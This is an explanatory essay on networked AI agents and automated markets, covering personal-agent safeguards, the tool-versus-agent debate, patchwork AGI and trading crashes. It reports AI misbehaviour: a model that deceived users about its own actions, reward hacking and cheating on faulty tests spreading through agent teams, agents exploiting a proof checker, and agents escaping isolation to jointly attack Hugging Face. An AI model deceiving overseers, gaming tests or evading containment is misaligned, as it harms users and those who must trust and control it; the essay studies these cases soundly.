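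People use these agents through their phones, but the agents run on servers. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), and each Muse user gets an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer on a server. A personal agent is as much a server-side system as a search engine or a trading program, though its reach is very different.

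| | Search engine | Trading system | Personal agent, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it takes in | Web pages, queries, clicks | Prices, sometimes news | The user's email, files and connected apps, plus the web |
| What it can change | What people see when they search | Orders on an exchange, and so the firm's money and the market price | Messages, forms, bookings and purchases made in the user's name |
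| How fast it acts | A fraction of a second per query, but a person takes the next step | Down to thousandths of a second or less, with no approval of each order | Seconds to hours, including while the user is away |
| Can anyone undo the effect? | Engineers can fix a ranking, but not what people did after reading it | The firm can trade back, but only at the new price | A user can delete a draft and cancel some bookings, but can't unsend most emails |
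| Who notices an error? | Often nobody, because users can't miss a page they never saw | The firm, usually through its losses | The user, on checking, or whoever received the message |

The trading system is the fastest of the three, but it can do only one kind of thing, while the slower personal agent can do almost anything its user does at a keyboard.

What an agent can do depends on its permissions. It needs read access to see data and write access to change it. Access to money or credentials (passwords, keys and card details) lets it pay for things or act as somebody else. If an agent misreads a page, the page doesn't change and the agent can read it again. What it reads may be private, but to leak it the agent also needs a way to send it out.

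Write access matters more because the mistakes affect other people, and the user can't always reverse them. Money and credentials are riskier still because they are so general. Permission to edit a calendar covers only calendars, but money can buy anything for sale, including other people's labour and more computing time, and a password lets a program do everything the account's owner can, often without the website being able to detect the difference. A permission can also give more access than intended. Many websites send password-reset links by email, so a program that can read an inbox may be able to get into other accounts.

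Both companies have built their safeguards around these distinctions. A system called Sentinel sits between Muse and the internet. As Constantin describes it, Sentinel treats reading and writing separately, puts time limits on permissions, lets low-risk tasks through and pauses for approval before anything consequential. Meta also says that it hides passwords and card details from Muse and that every action leaves an audit trail. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes custom rules and a separate check before an agent acts. The agents OpenAI sells to businesses need human approval by default for any action that can write, according to its *Workspace agents security overview*.

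Hiding a password from an agent stops it from copying the password or giving it away, but the agent can still do damage inside an account that is already open. The audit trail is useful only if something other than the agent keeps it. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), a summary of reporting by the newsletter Platformer, says that OpenAI had just scrapped another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and had not done.

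### Will a system that only answers be turned into one that acts?

Users of a search engine decide what to do with the results. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that far more capable systems could work the same way. He was reviewing an institute that worked on the dangers of AI. His model was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The driver is free to ignore it.

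Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent. Both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the data they have. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, whereas an agent carries out the action. He thought programmers could separate calculating from executing in nearly all modern software and leave out the executing. A tool would then have no reason to deceive anyone, and he argued that the tool should be "our default picture" of how general AI would work.

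One objection was that a tool needs data, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that the tool can take its existing data as fixed and recommend what people should collect next. Another objection was that teams racing for power would build agents anyway. He answered that anyone who did so would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of "shortsighted greed", and that security measures were needed to stop people launching unsafe agents. This assumes that launching an agent is an exceptional and reckless act, but Meta and OpenAI now sell agents by monthly subscription.

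Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute responded in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, and the essayist Gwern Branwen made the economic case more directly in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Gwern starts from Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up only some of its steps. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time each decision takes, even an infinitely fast machine can speed up the whole process by a factor of at most 1/*h*. A trading firm whose human supervisor takes up half the time can at most double its speed, while a rival that removes the supervisor has no such limit.

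Chess went through a similar change. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Gwern writes that by around 2007, the humans' mistakes increasingly decided games, and sometimes the mistake was just a misclick.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. An agent can act as a tool by only giving answers, and it can also choose which data to learn from and how long to think about each problem. So the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This is plausible for performance, provided the agent has enough data to learn when not to act, but it leaves out the harm that mistakes can cause. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the adoption of agents, though the pressure to adopt them remains.

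Gwern also used Karnofsky's Google Maps example to argue against him. The program controls no cars, but it changes the traffic because drivers follow its directions. It can even make everyone slower, an effect known as Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers can choose between two routes to work, each with a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes a minute for every hundred cars on it. The drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. Then an app shows everyone a shortcut that links the two narrow roads and takes no time. All 4,000 drivers now use both narrow roads, at 40 minutes each, and the trip takes 80 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back alone, because that would take 85. A program with no actuators can have large effects if enough people do what it recommends.

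Commercial products have so far fitted Gwern's view better, though Karnofsky was right that tools would come before agents. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, a forum post written eleven years after Karnofsky's essay, credited him with partly foreseeing the generative AI boom, but observed that people were turning the new systems into agents as fast as they could. OpenAI did so in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* describes a model that combined Deep Research, which wrote reports, with Operator, which carried out tasks in a remote browser. The model could also run code and connect to outside services such as Google Drive.

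Early demand has been strong. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026), though this figure doesn't measure how many rely on the agent. Bell (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse* that Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps. Meta plans to fund Muse by taking a cut of transactions. This gives the company a direct interest in having Muse act, since it earns no commission when Muse only recommends a hotel.

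Computing costs had been holding agents back. OpenAI at first offered Dots only to subscribers paying $100 a month, and the head of ChatGPT's consumer business said reaching a mass market would take a breakthrough in efficiency. On 2 December 2026, the company opened Dots to subscribers paying $20 a month. Forlini reports that OpenAI had begun routing tasks to cheaper models, and that its new GPT-6.2 Sol cost about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on more challenging everyday tasks.

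These products still work like Karnofsky's tool at the approval step. When Muse stops before a consequential purchase, it has calculated an action and leaves the decision to a person. Gwern's argument applies here too. Every approval takes some of the user's time, and a user who has approved a hundred sensible purchases may not look closely at the next one. OpenAI already lets the people who set up its workspace agents change when approval is required.

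## Can general intelligence arise in a network that nobody designed to have it?

Under the unplanned-origin claim, general intelligence would appear in a network whose builders weren't trying to create it. Meta and OpenAI, by contrast, turned their models into agents on purpose.

### The internet that wakes up

In the oldest version of the claim, the network is the internet. The Belgian systems theorist Francis Heylighen, in *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, uses "global brain" for the intelligent network that people form together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. Nobody controls this network, and its knowledge is spread over all its parts. Heylighen traces the idea back well before computers. The philosopher Herbert Spencer said in the late nineteenth century that society is an organism, though he thought the comparison failed for the mind, because a society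 has no single organ that thinks. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a permanent world encyclopaedia, which he called a world brain. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin imagined the earth enclosed in "a single thinking envelope".

In most of these accounts, people are part of the brain. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence* (2013), Heylighen argues that superhuman intelligence will be distributed across all people and artefacts rather than contained in a single AI system. This could be true even if no machine matches skilled people on its own. The popular version leaves people out. Weinbaum and Veitas remark in a footnote to *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) that many people expect the internet to awaken one day as a conscious superintelligence, and that some think this is already happening.

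In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the AI theorist Marcus Hutter listed "the awakening of the Internet" among the main paths to a singularity, by which he meant infinite progress in a finite time. The others were uploaded human minds, reasoning software, agents that learn from experience and programs that evolve. He gave the internet only that one phrase, and for the rest of the paper he assumed a society of software agents, each already intelligent enough to help build a better generation.

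In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a network might become superintelligent through deliberate improvements, without anyone designing the whole. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, he thought that networks of people become more capable through better communication, better incentives, less bureaucratic failure and better ways of pooling information. He counted the internet as a whole among the networks that might become superintelligent. In the version he found more plausible, engineers spend years improving search, data formats, software agents and the protocols between them, until somebody adds the last part the network needs. He did not expect the internet to become superintelligent just because it was big.

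### What would push a network towards intelligence?

Some global-brain writers relied on size. The complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress noted that complex systems tend to reach a new level of organisation once they have enough parts communicating fast enough. He compared the brain's 10 billion neurons with the world's almost 10 billion people. Heylighen dismisses this as a coarse analogy and adds that the brain has more like 100 billion neurons, so the population isn't close to the supposed threshold. A more basic problem is that a human liver also has more than 100 billion cells but doesn't think. Intelligence depends on how the parts are connected and what each does with the signals it receives.

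Human networks offer some evidence that size alone achieves little. In the comments under *Superintelligence 5*, another instalment of the reading group, a participant reported measuring scientific output with four lists of significant advances. By this measure, the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, while the number of scientists probably grew by about as much. The participant blamed the way science is organised, since no scientist can read more than a small fraction of what the others publish. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. If they are right, the figures are weaker evidence about networks, because later scientists worked on harder problems.

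Another objection is that the internet has no learning signal, such as the errors that developers measure when they train a model. Routers forward a packet of data the same way whether it contains a proof or an advertisement, and nothing in the network records which was worth sending. There is no reason to expect a network without a score or a goal to become more competent as it grows.

The lack of a signal matters because useful designs are rare. A device with 300 on-off switches has 2³⁰⁰ possible settings, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. If only one setting works, nobody will find it by chance. But if the device shows after each flip whether the setting has moved closer to the right one, 300 trial flips are enough. A modern model has billions of parameters and many good settings, but finding one still requires feedback.

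Anyone who argues that general intelligence could arise unplanned in a network has to explain where the feedback needed to develop it would come from. A designer need not provide that feedback, since natural selection produced human intelligence without one, though it took billions of years and an enormous number of organisms.

In 1996, Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen designed algorithms that strengthen the web links people often follow in sequence and eventually replace the sequence with a single link. If many readers go from a page about coffee prices to one about Brazil and then to one about frost, the algorithms would link coffee prices directly to frost. A later model, which Heylighen describes in *The Global Brain*, treats people and devices as agents joined by links of varying strength. Problems and opportunities travel along the links, and a link grows stronger whenever an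 agent benefits from something that arrived through it.

This is a learning signal that resembles how connections between neurons strengthen with use. But it rewards the web for taking people where they want to go, much as a search engine's score does. The people still supply the reasoning that makes the destination useful. Others can also exploit the signal, as website owners did when they built pages full of links to fool search engines that counted links.

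Weinbaum and Veitas object to the demand for a goal. They start from Legg and Hutter's definition, that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which assumes an agent with clear boundaries and its own goals. Weinbaum and Veitas want to explain how a system comes to have these, and they suggest that goals can form gradually as the parts of a network interact. Babies do develop most of their goals after birth, but they start with evolved drives such as hunger and pain. The argument shows that a network without a goal today might acquire one. It doesn't establish what would make that goal demanding, or how an observer could tell that the process had begun.

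Competition among firms is a better candidate for the selection process. Selection needs variation, copying and unequal success, and the market for networked services has all three. Firms try different products, customers pay for the ones that work, and rivals imitate the winners. The pursuit of profit can therefore lead thousands of engineers to build better search, agents and protocols without any of them having the whole network in mind. Bostrom describes a similar process.

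But this kind of selection acts on each firm's product, because a firm earns more when its own service improves, whether or not the network as a whole becomes more intelligent. Heylighen discusses a similar difficulty in biology. Single cells have joined into organisms, and individuals into societies, but such transitions are rare because free riders, which take the benefits of cooperation without contributing, can ruin a group. He replies that members of closely connected groups strongly pressure one another to conform, and that groups with more cooperative rules outcompete the rest. This can explain how cooperation spreads from small groups to larger ones, but not how it spreads to the whole internet, because there is only one internet and it has no rivals.

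Competition also gives firms a reason to aim for general intelligence. Once a firm sees that customers will pay more for a system that can do almost anything, it will try to build one. For general intelligence to arise unplanned, it would have to emerge in the network before anyone noticed that it was profitable.

### Abilities that nobody specified

In a middle case between the designed machine and the accidental one, developers build a model deliberately but don't specify what it will be able to do. OpenAI trained GPT-2, a language model it announced in 2019, to predict the next word on web pages. It had removed the pages that weren't in English, yet the model could translate a little from French, apparently because some English pages contained French. The translations were poor, but nobody had programmed the model to translate or set out to train it to do so. Later, larger models learned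 to do arithmetic, write code and pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, all from training on prediction.

Unwanted traits can also appear without anyone designing them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) cites OpenAI's account of a feedback loop that caused several models to fixate on creatures such as goblins. The paper's main subject is reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in how people measure its work. It reproduces the results of a test in which the rate of reward hacking was 80 per cent with the original instructions and 70 per cent when the prompt said "Please do not reward hack." The rate was 95 per cent when the prompt asked for only the methods that the task's designer had probably intended.

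These cases support the claim that a model's abilities can arise unplanned. Developers can't list in advance everything a model will learn, so it could turn out to be more general than they expected. But the cases don't support the claim that the system itself can arise unplanned. OpenAI chose the data, the training objective and the hardware, and it started the training run because it wanted a more capable model. The developers supplied a score and a procedure for improving it, both of which the internet lacks. They could also test the model before releasing it.

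The case would be closer to the full claim if the company had wanted something narrow. Suppose a search firm trains a large predictor only to guess what users will type next, and it turns out to be capable of most office work. Nobody would have designed it to be generally intelligent, but the intelligence would still belong to one model with one owner, not to the network around it.

### The patchwork hypothesis

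In the most developed modern version of the claim, the network consists of AI agents instead of web pages. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper from December 2025, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can perform any task people routinely perform. They argue that it may first appear as a "patchwork", a group of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools. The general intelligence would belong to the group, just as a research institute can solve problems that no member could solve alone.

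The paper illustrates this with a financial report that may be beyond any one agent:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the work and asks Agent B for data.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings.
4. Agent D, which can run code, analyses the trends in those figures and the market news.
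5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

Suppose one agent can find a company's filing but might misread its tables, and another can read the tables but can't calculate a trend. Together with an agent that can calculate one, they can produce a financial analysis that none of them could produce alone. In a larger network, agents would pass each task to whichever agent does it best or has the right tool, and would split or restate a task that none of them could handle. Dividing the work also gets round the limits of individual models, such as how much text each can consider at once or what data it was trained on.

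The example is limited evidence for an unplanned origin, because somebody designed Agent A to coordinate the others and a financial report is a single kind of task. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that developers may build modular systems intentionally, and say those developers could add safeguards as they go. They are more worried about a patchwork that forms spontaneously as agents from many firms find and hire one another, and that might go unrecognised at first.

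Eric Drexler, an American engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, had made a similar proposal in 2019 under the name Comprehensive AI Services. He expected superintelligent abilities to come from many services working together, each with a bounded task, rather than from one all-purpose agent. Tomašev and colleagues credit this model as a precedent and present their own contribution as an account of the safety problems, with a plan for governing the markets in which agents trade.

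#### Why many cheap specialists?

The case for a patchwork is mainly economic. A frontier model, one of the most capable available, costs too much for most tasks, so businesses choose a cheaper model that is good enough. Suppose a frontier model costs $1 per task and a specialist costs 5 cents. A company with 1,000 tasks, 950 of them routine, would pay $1,000 to use the frontier model for everything, but only $97.50 if it gave the routine tasks to the specialist. Tomašev and colleagues expect such savings to create a market full of specialised agents and software that directs tasks to them. Even if frontier models become much cheaper, a specialist may still cost slightly less.

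The arithmetic explains why a network would contain many specialists, but not why the network would be more intelligent than its best member. In the example, the 50 hard tasks still go to the frontier model. The company saves money but gains no new abilities. The network would gain new abilities only from tasks like the financial report, in which each agent contributes something the others lack.

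Agents also need a way to find and understand one another. The paper names two shared protocols for this. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 to connect AI systems to data sources and tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent in 2025 for communication between agents. Connecting every pair of 100 services separately would take 4,950 connectors, but with a common protocol each service needs only one. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of these standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and a patchwork AGI will take longer to appear, but if it becomes almost effortless, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

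The network's abilities could also jump suddenly, without any agent improving, if a new and better orchestrator started matching tasks with agents and tools that were already there. Such an orchestrator would be a more specific version of Bostrom's missing part. But an orchestrator may not be necessary, because agents might borrow or buy skills from each other directly.

#### People as parts

Some of the specialists could be human. An agent network might hire people for physical work or narrow expert tasks, while the network itself sets the objectives and coordinates the work. Tomašev and colleagues count this as a patchwork AGI in a weaker sense. They recognise that this could make the idea trivial, since almost any system would count as generally intelligent if it could ask a person for help. They therefore consider how much the people do and decide.

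Commenters on *SRG 4* raised the same problem in 2014. One argued that a team of people with better and better weak AI has no upper limit to its intelligence, and another answered that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI. A useful test is to remove the people from the network and see what it can still do. If it can no longer diagnose an illness or draft a contract, those abilities came from the people.

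#### How would anyone notice?

Testers can evaluate a single model directly, but a patchwork of agents might become generally intelligent at no clear moment. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for a network that routinely solves tasks none of its members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new collaborations produce new abilities, and which agents communicate with each other. A stable cluster of agents that exchange a lot of information might be what the paper calls an "intelligence core". If the abilities build up gradually, the trend may be more informative than any threshold.

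The communication map is the least reliable of these signs, because a payment system or a group of spam programs could also form a busy, stable cluster. The comparison with individual members is much better evidence, but someone has to test the members separately, and in an open market the members may belong to hundreds of firms.

### Single models have caught up

When Tomašev and colleagues wrote the paper, they could say that no individual model had come close to having all the abilities that general intelligence requires. They noted that most models had a time horizon below three hours on software tasks, meaning that they completed fewer than half of the tasks that take a skilled person three hours.

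That description is now out of date. The strongest public models of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. One model can do the work of all four agents: searching the web, reading the filings, running the code and writing the report. ChatGPT agent already had all these functions five months before the paper appeared.

This doesn't refute the cost argument. OpenAI sends some of the tasks its Dots receive to cheaper models, much as the paper predicted. But those models are closer to small generalists than to narrow specialists, since they can also write, code and answer questions on almost any subject. OpenAI owns all of them and coordinates them deliberately.

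Better single models make it less likely that a patchwork will come first. By definition, a patchwork AGI is general only as a group. Once a single agent in the network is an advanced machine intelligence, the network no longer needs to be one. Tomašev and colleagues consider it an advantage for the agents to be copies of one model, because copies are less likely to work at cross-purposes. Copies with different tools can divide up a job, but if the model they share is general, the intelligence came from its training rather than from the network.

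*Superintelligence 5* also argues that collective intelligence works best on tasks that people can split into parts. A comparable single system that runs faster should do at least as well, because it avoids communication overhead and can try different approaches one after another. Groups keep an advantage where their members have information or permissions that no single system is allowed to have. For example, a hospital's agent and a bank's agent may each have access to records that the other can't see, however intelligent either becomes.

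### What groups of agents did in 2026

Researchers can now observe large groups of agents directly. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Sumer Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with preregistered designs and predictions, involving six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests had a wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to get around the tests. An agent could honestly submit correct code and fail, stop and report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer.

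When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid put agents in teams with a shared record of each member's work, which was marked "accepted" if it passed the tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. He traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The effect was much larger once a teammate's cheat appeared in the record.

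| What the agents had seen | Cheated | Comparison | Cheated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% | Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% | None in this experiment | – |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% | An empty record on the earlier problem | 32% |
| A cheat by at least one neighbour in a network of 256 agents | 44% | No cheating neighbour | 2% |

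In the network experiment, each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, and Vaid planted one agent that cheated in every round. The share of cheaters rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over the next three rounds, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings. Warnings worked less well after the system had accepted a cheat. In one team experiment, 82 per cent still cheated after a warning if the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20 per cent if the cheat had no label.

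Nobody told the agents in Vaid's teams to copy one another, and testing them one at a time would have missed most of the problem. Will Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* likewise concludes from real cases that the safety properties of individual agents often don't carry over to groups. But Vaid's agents spread a willingness to break a rule, and some of them already cheated when alone, so the group had not gained an ability that its members lacked. Team size by itself also had little effect. With an empty record and no sentence about acceptance, 2 of 159 agents cheated in teams of 256, and none of 155 did in teams of seven.

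The results may not apply to every model or kind of work. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, and 14 of the experiments used a single OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model Vaid tested, never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The spread of cheating also faded when the context changed, and in the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem.

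Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating can also start without being planted. The technology site tbreak reports on a Google DeepMind case study from September 2026 in which 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures. One agent found a hole in the program that checked the proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions had spread through a shared library to all the remaining problems. Other agents audited the fakes, warned their peers, boycotted the task and filed complaints without human prompting. The group had stopped doing mathematics and split into opposing factions that nobody had designed.

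The largest case was an accident. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate during a cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

This is closer to a patchwork than anything in Vaid's study, because the agents cooperated and reached milestones that METR, an independent evaluator, concluded they could not have reached alone. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group, which is the opposite of free riding. So a group of agents can divide labour in a way its owner neither planned nor wanted, and can gain abilities by doing so.

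However, Tomašev and colleagues' test requires new abilities across many fields, and these agents had one narrow aim, to pass the evaluation. Nobody planned how they organised themselves, but they were instances of a few models that OpenAI had deliberately trained to be highly capable, and they already had their skills in programming, planning and persuasion when they began working together.

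## What do automated markets show about networked machines that outpace people?

Programs on different firms' servers had been interacting on stock and futures exchanges, with real money at stake, for decades before the agent groups of 2026. The exchanges keep a record of every trade. Nothing like Tyler's super trader has appeared there, but the record shows what happens when many simple programs work faster than the people responsible for them.

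### Thirty-six minutes in May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered, an event known as the flash crash. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees shares, investigated it together. Their staffs released the main findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. The findings centre on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies. Each contract was worth about $50,000, and it traded only on one electronic exchange, owned by CME Group.

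Prices were already volatile that day. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in shares it owned. The program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. These programs soon began passing the contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts, about half the total volume, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the joint report.

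This mattered because the fund's program set its selling rate by trading volume. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, a program with a 9 per cent target tries to sell 9,000 in the next. If traders pass the same contracts around and volume doubles, the target rises to 18,000, even though nobody new wants to buy. The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. Other firms spread the fall to the stock market by buying cheap E-minis and selling shares at the same time.

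By 2:45:28 the orders waiting to buy E-minis totalled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying to the Senate for CME Group, described a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts. So roughly $58 million of selling moved the whole index by about 1.2 per cent.

An automatic safeguard called Stop Logic then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. It was designed to interrupt chains of stop orders, which are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level. Each sale can push the price low enough to trigger another. During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange executed none. Trading then resumed with an auction. The first price was slightly higher than the last one before the pause, and the E-mini rose more than 40 points in the next three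 minutes, according to a letter from CME Group.

The pause did not cover shares, and some of them kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds took place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. The exchanges later cancelled these trades. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal.

### Were the fast traders to blame?

Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, studied the E-mini trades of more than 15,000 accounts on the day of the crash and the three days before it. They classed 16 accounts as high-frequency traders because these accounts traded the most while keeping their holdings small. The 16 accounts made up 34 per cent of trading volume on the earlier days and 29 per cent on the day of the crash.

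The main finding is that the high-frequency traders behaved as usual. When prices collapsed, their second-by-second buying and selling kept the same relationship to price changes, while that of slower market makers did not. The high-frequency traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts between them, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500, so neither group could have absorbed a sell order for 75,000. The high-frequency traders did not start the crash, but they did little to cushion it, and just before the pause they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts while prices were falling further.

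The programs behaved normally, which isn't very reassuring, because an engineer who tested any one of them alone would probably have found nothing wrong. The crash came from how they interacted when a large seller arrived and buyers were scarce. Vaid's agents posed the same difficulty for testers because they cheated far more in teams than alone.

People still disagree about the cause. The data company Nanex argued that the fund's program never submitted orders that would execute immediately, which would make it an unlikely cause. Menkveld and Yueshen, whose study Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its orders were of that kind. CME Group's review, soon after the crash, found no evidence of illegal activity. Five years later, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader based near London, with placing large E-mini orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the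 crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016. *AI ethics and systemic risks in finance* concludes from the official reports and later research that interactions between algorithms make it hard to isolate any one trader's part. After a similar crash in US government bonds in October 2014, regulators found no single cause.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

At Knight Capital, by contrast, one program did malfunction, and the cause is well documented. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm prepared for a new trading scheme that began on 1 August 2012. Knight had to install new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to exchanges, but a technician missed one of them and nobody checked the work.

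The eighth server still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a yes/no setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so the new orders activated it. Power Peg was supposed to split a customer's order into smaller ones and stop once it had bought or sold enough shares. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted those shares, without testing Power Peg again, so the server kept sending orders when it should have stopped.

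Knight's faulty system turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks within about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. Closing these positions cost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for each minute the fault lasted.

Knight's staff had three-quarters of an hour, which was enough time to switch off the computer. They failed because they didn't know what was wrong, and nothing in Knight's systems would stop the orders until they found out. The systems had sent 97 automatic emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read such messages. Senior employees saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but it didn't show the limits and lagged when trading was heavy. One account that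 was filling up had a limit of $2 million, which no automatic control enforced. At the positions' average rate of growth, the account would have passed that limit in about a second.

The technology team tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which switched on Power Peg there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting first and diagnosing afterwards would have lost Knight much less money, but someone would have needed the authority to interrupt a large business on incomplete evidence.

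### Price jumps that nobody has time to see

A group led by the physicist Neil Johnson argued in *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (Johnson, Zhao et al., 2013) that people play no part in the shortest market events. The paper built on a 2012 preprint, *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, which sets out the data and method. The group searched US stock prices from 2006 to 2011 for moves of more than 0.8 per cent in under 1.5 seconds, in which the price changed at least ten times in the same direction. They found 18,520 of these crashes and spikes, about 12 per trading day.

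Johnson and colleagues also found that the sizes of jumps lasting longer than a second followed a power law, in which doubling the size always divides the frequency by the same factor. The pattern broke down when they included jumps shorter than about 650 milliseconds for crashes and 950 milliseconds for spikes. A chess grandmaster takes about 650 milliseconds to notice that her king is in checkmate. The researchers therefore interpreted this change as a shift from a market of people and machines to an "all-machine phase".

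Their explanation is crowding. In their model, each trader looks at the last *m* price moves, up or down, and picks a strategy that has worked recently. There are 2^(*m*+1) different strategies for *N* traders to choose from, and what matters is the ratio:

η = 2^(*m*+1) ÷ *N*

People can draw on a long memory and many kinds of information, so η is above 1 and few traders share a strategy. Very fast programs have to be simple, and with *m* = 3 they have only 16 strategies to choose from. If 1,000 programs are trading, about 60 use each strategy, and those 60 buy or sell together. By the preprint's formula, the standard deviation of price changes is at least 144 units, compared with about 32 if the programs act independently. In the university's press release, *Researchers find sudden rise of global ecology of interacting robots* (2013), Johnson called such a group a "cyber mob".

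The model shows that crowding could produce jumps like these, but not that it did. The price data did not identify who had traded, and the preprint acknowledged that choosing between explanations might require that information. A fast price move also doesn't require a fast decision, because one person can place an order large enough to use up the offers at a dozen prices within milliseconds.

Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) tested this possibility on 5,529 price jumps from 2007 and 2008 in *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*. In about 60 per cent of the jumps, a single order moved the best available price by at least 0.5 per cent. In more than 40 per cent, one order was enough to meet the 0.8 per cent criterion. Goldman Sachs shares, which had many gaps between the prices on offer, jumped 124 times in 2008, while the heavily traded shares of Apple jumped nine times. The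 study is limited by its data, which recorded times only to the nearest second.

Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, used much more finely timed data and reached a similar conclusion. Among 100 heavily traded stocks, they found 526 price jumps in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021, though 444 of the 2021 jumps were in American Airlines on one day, during a burst of speculative buying. The gap between buying and selling prices typically widened before a jump began, and the biggest moves tended to follow small amounts of trading. They infer that most jumps occur when traders cancel waiting orders and a new order falls into the gap, which both people and programs can cause.

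This explains most small jumps better than a mass reaction by machines does. Machines may still have contributed, because by 2021 programs placed and cancelled most of the orders, and neither study established why the gaps opened. Small jumps also don't necessarily explain large crashes. *Heterogeneous Criticality in High Frequency Finance* (Turiel and Aste, 2022) found that small crashes affecting several stocks at once mostly involved thinly traded stocks, while heavily traded stocks dominated the large ones.

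### Pauses, limits and kill switches

Regulators and exchanges now use several kinds of automatic or emergency control. They act at different points, and each leaves a gap.

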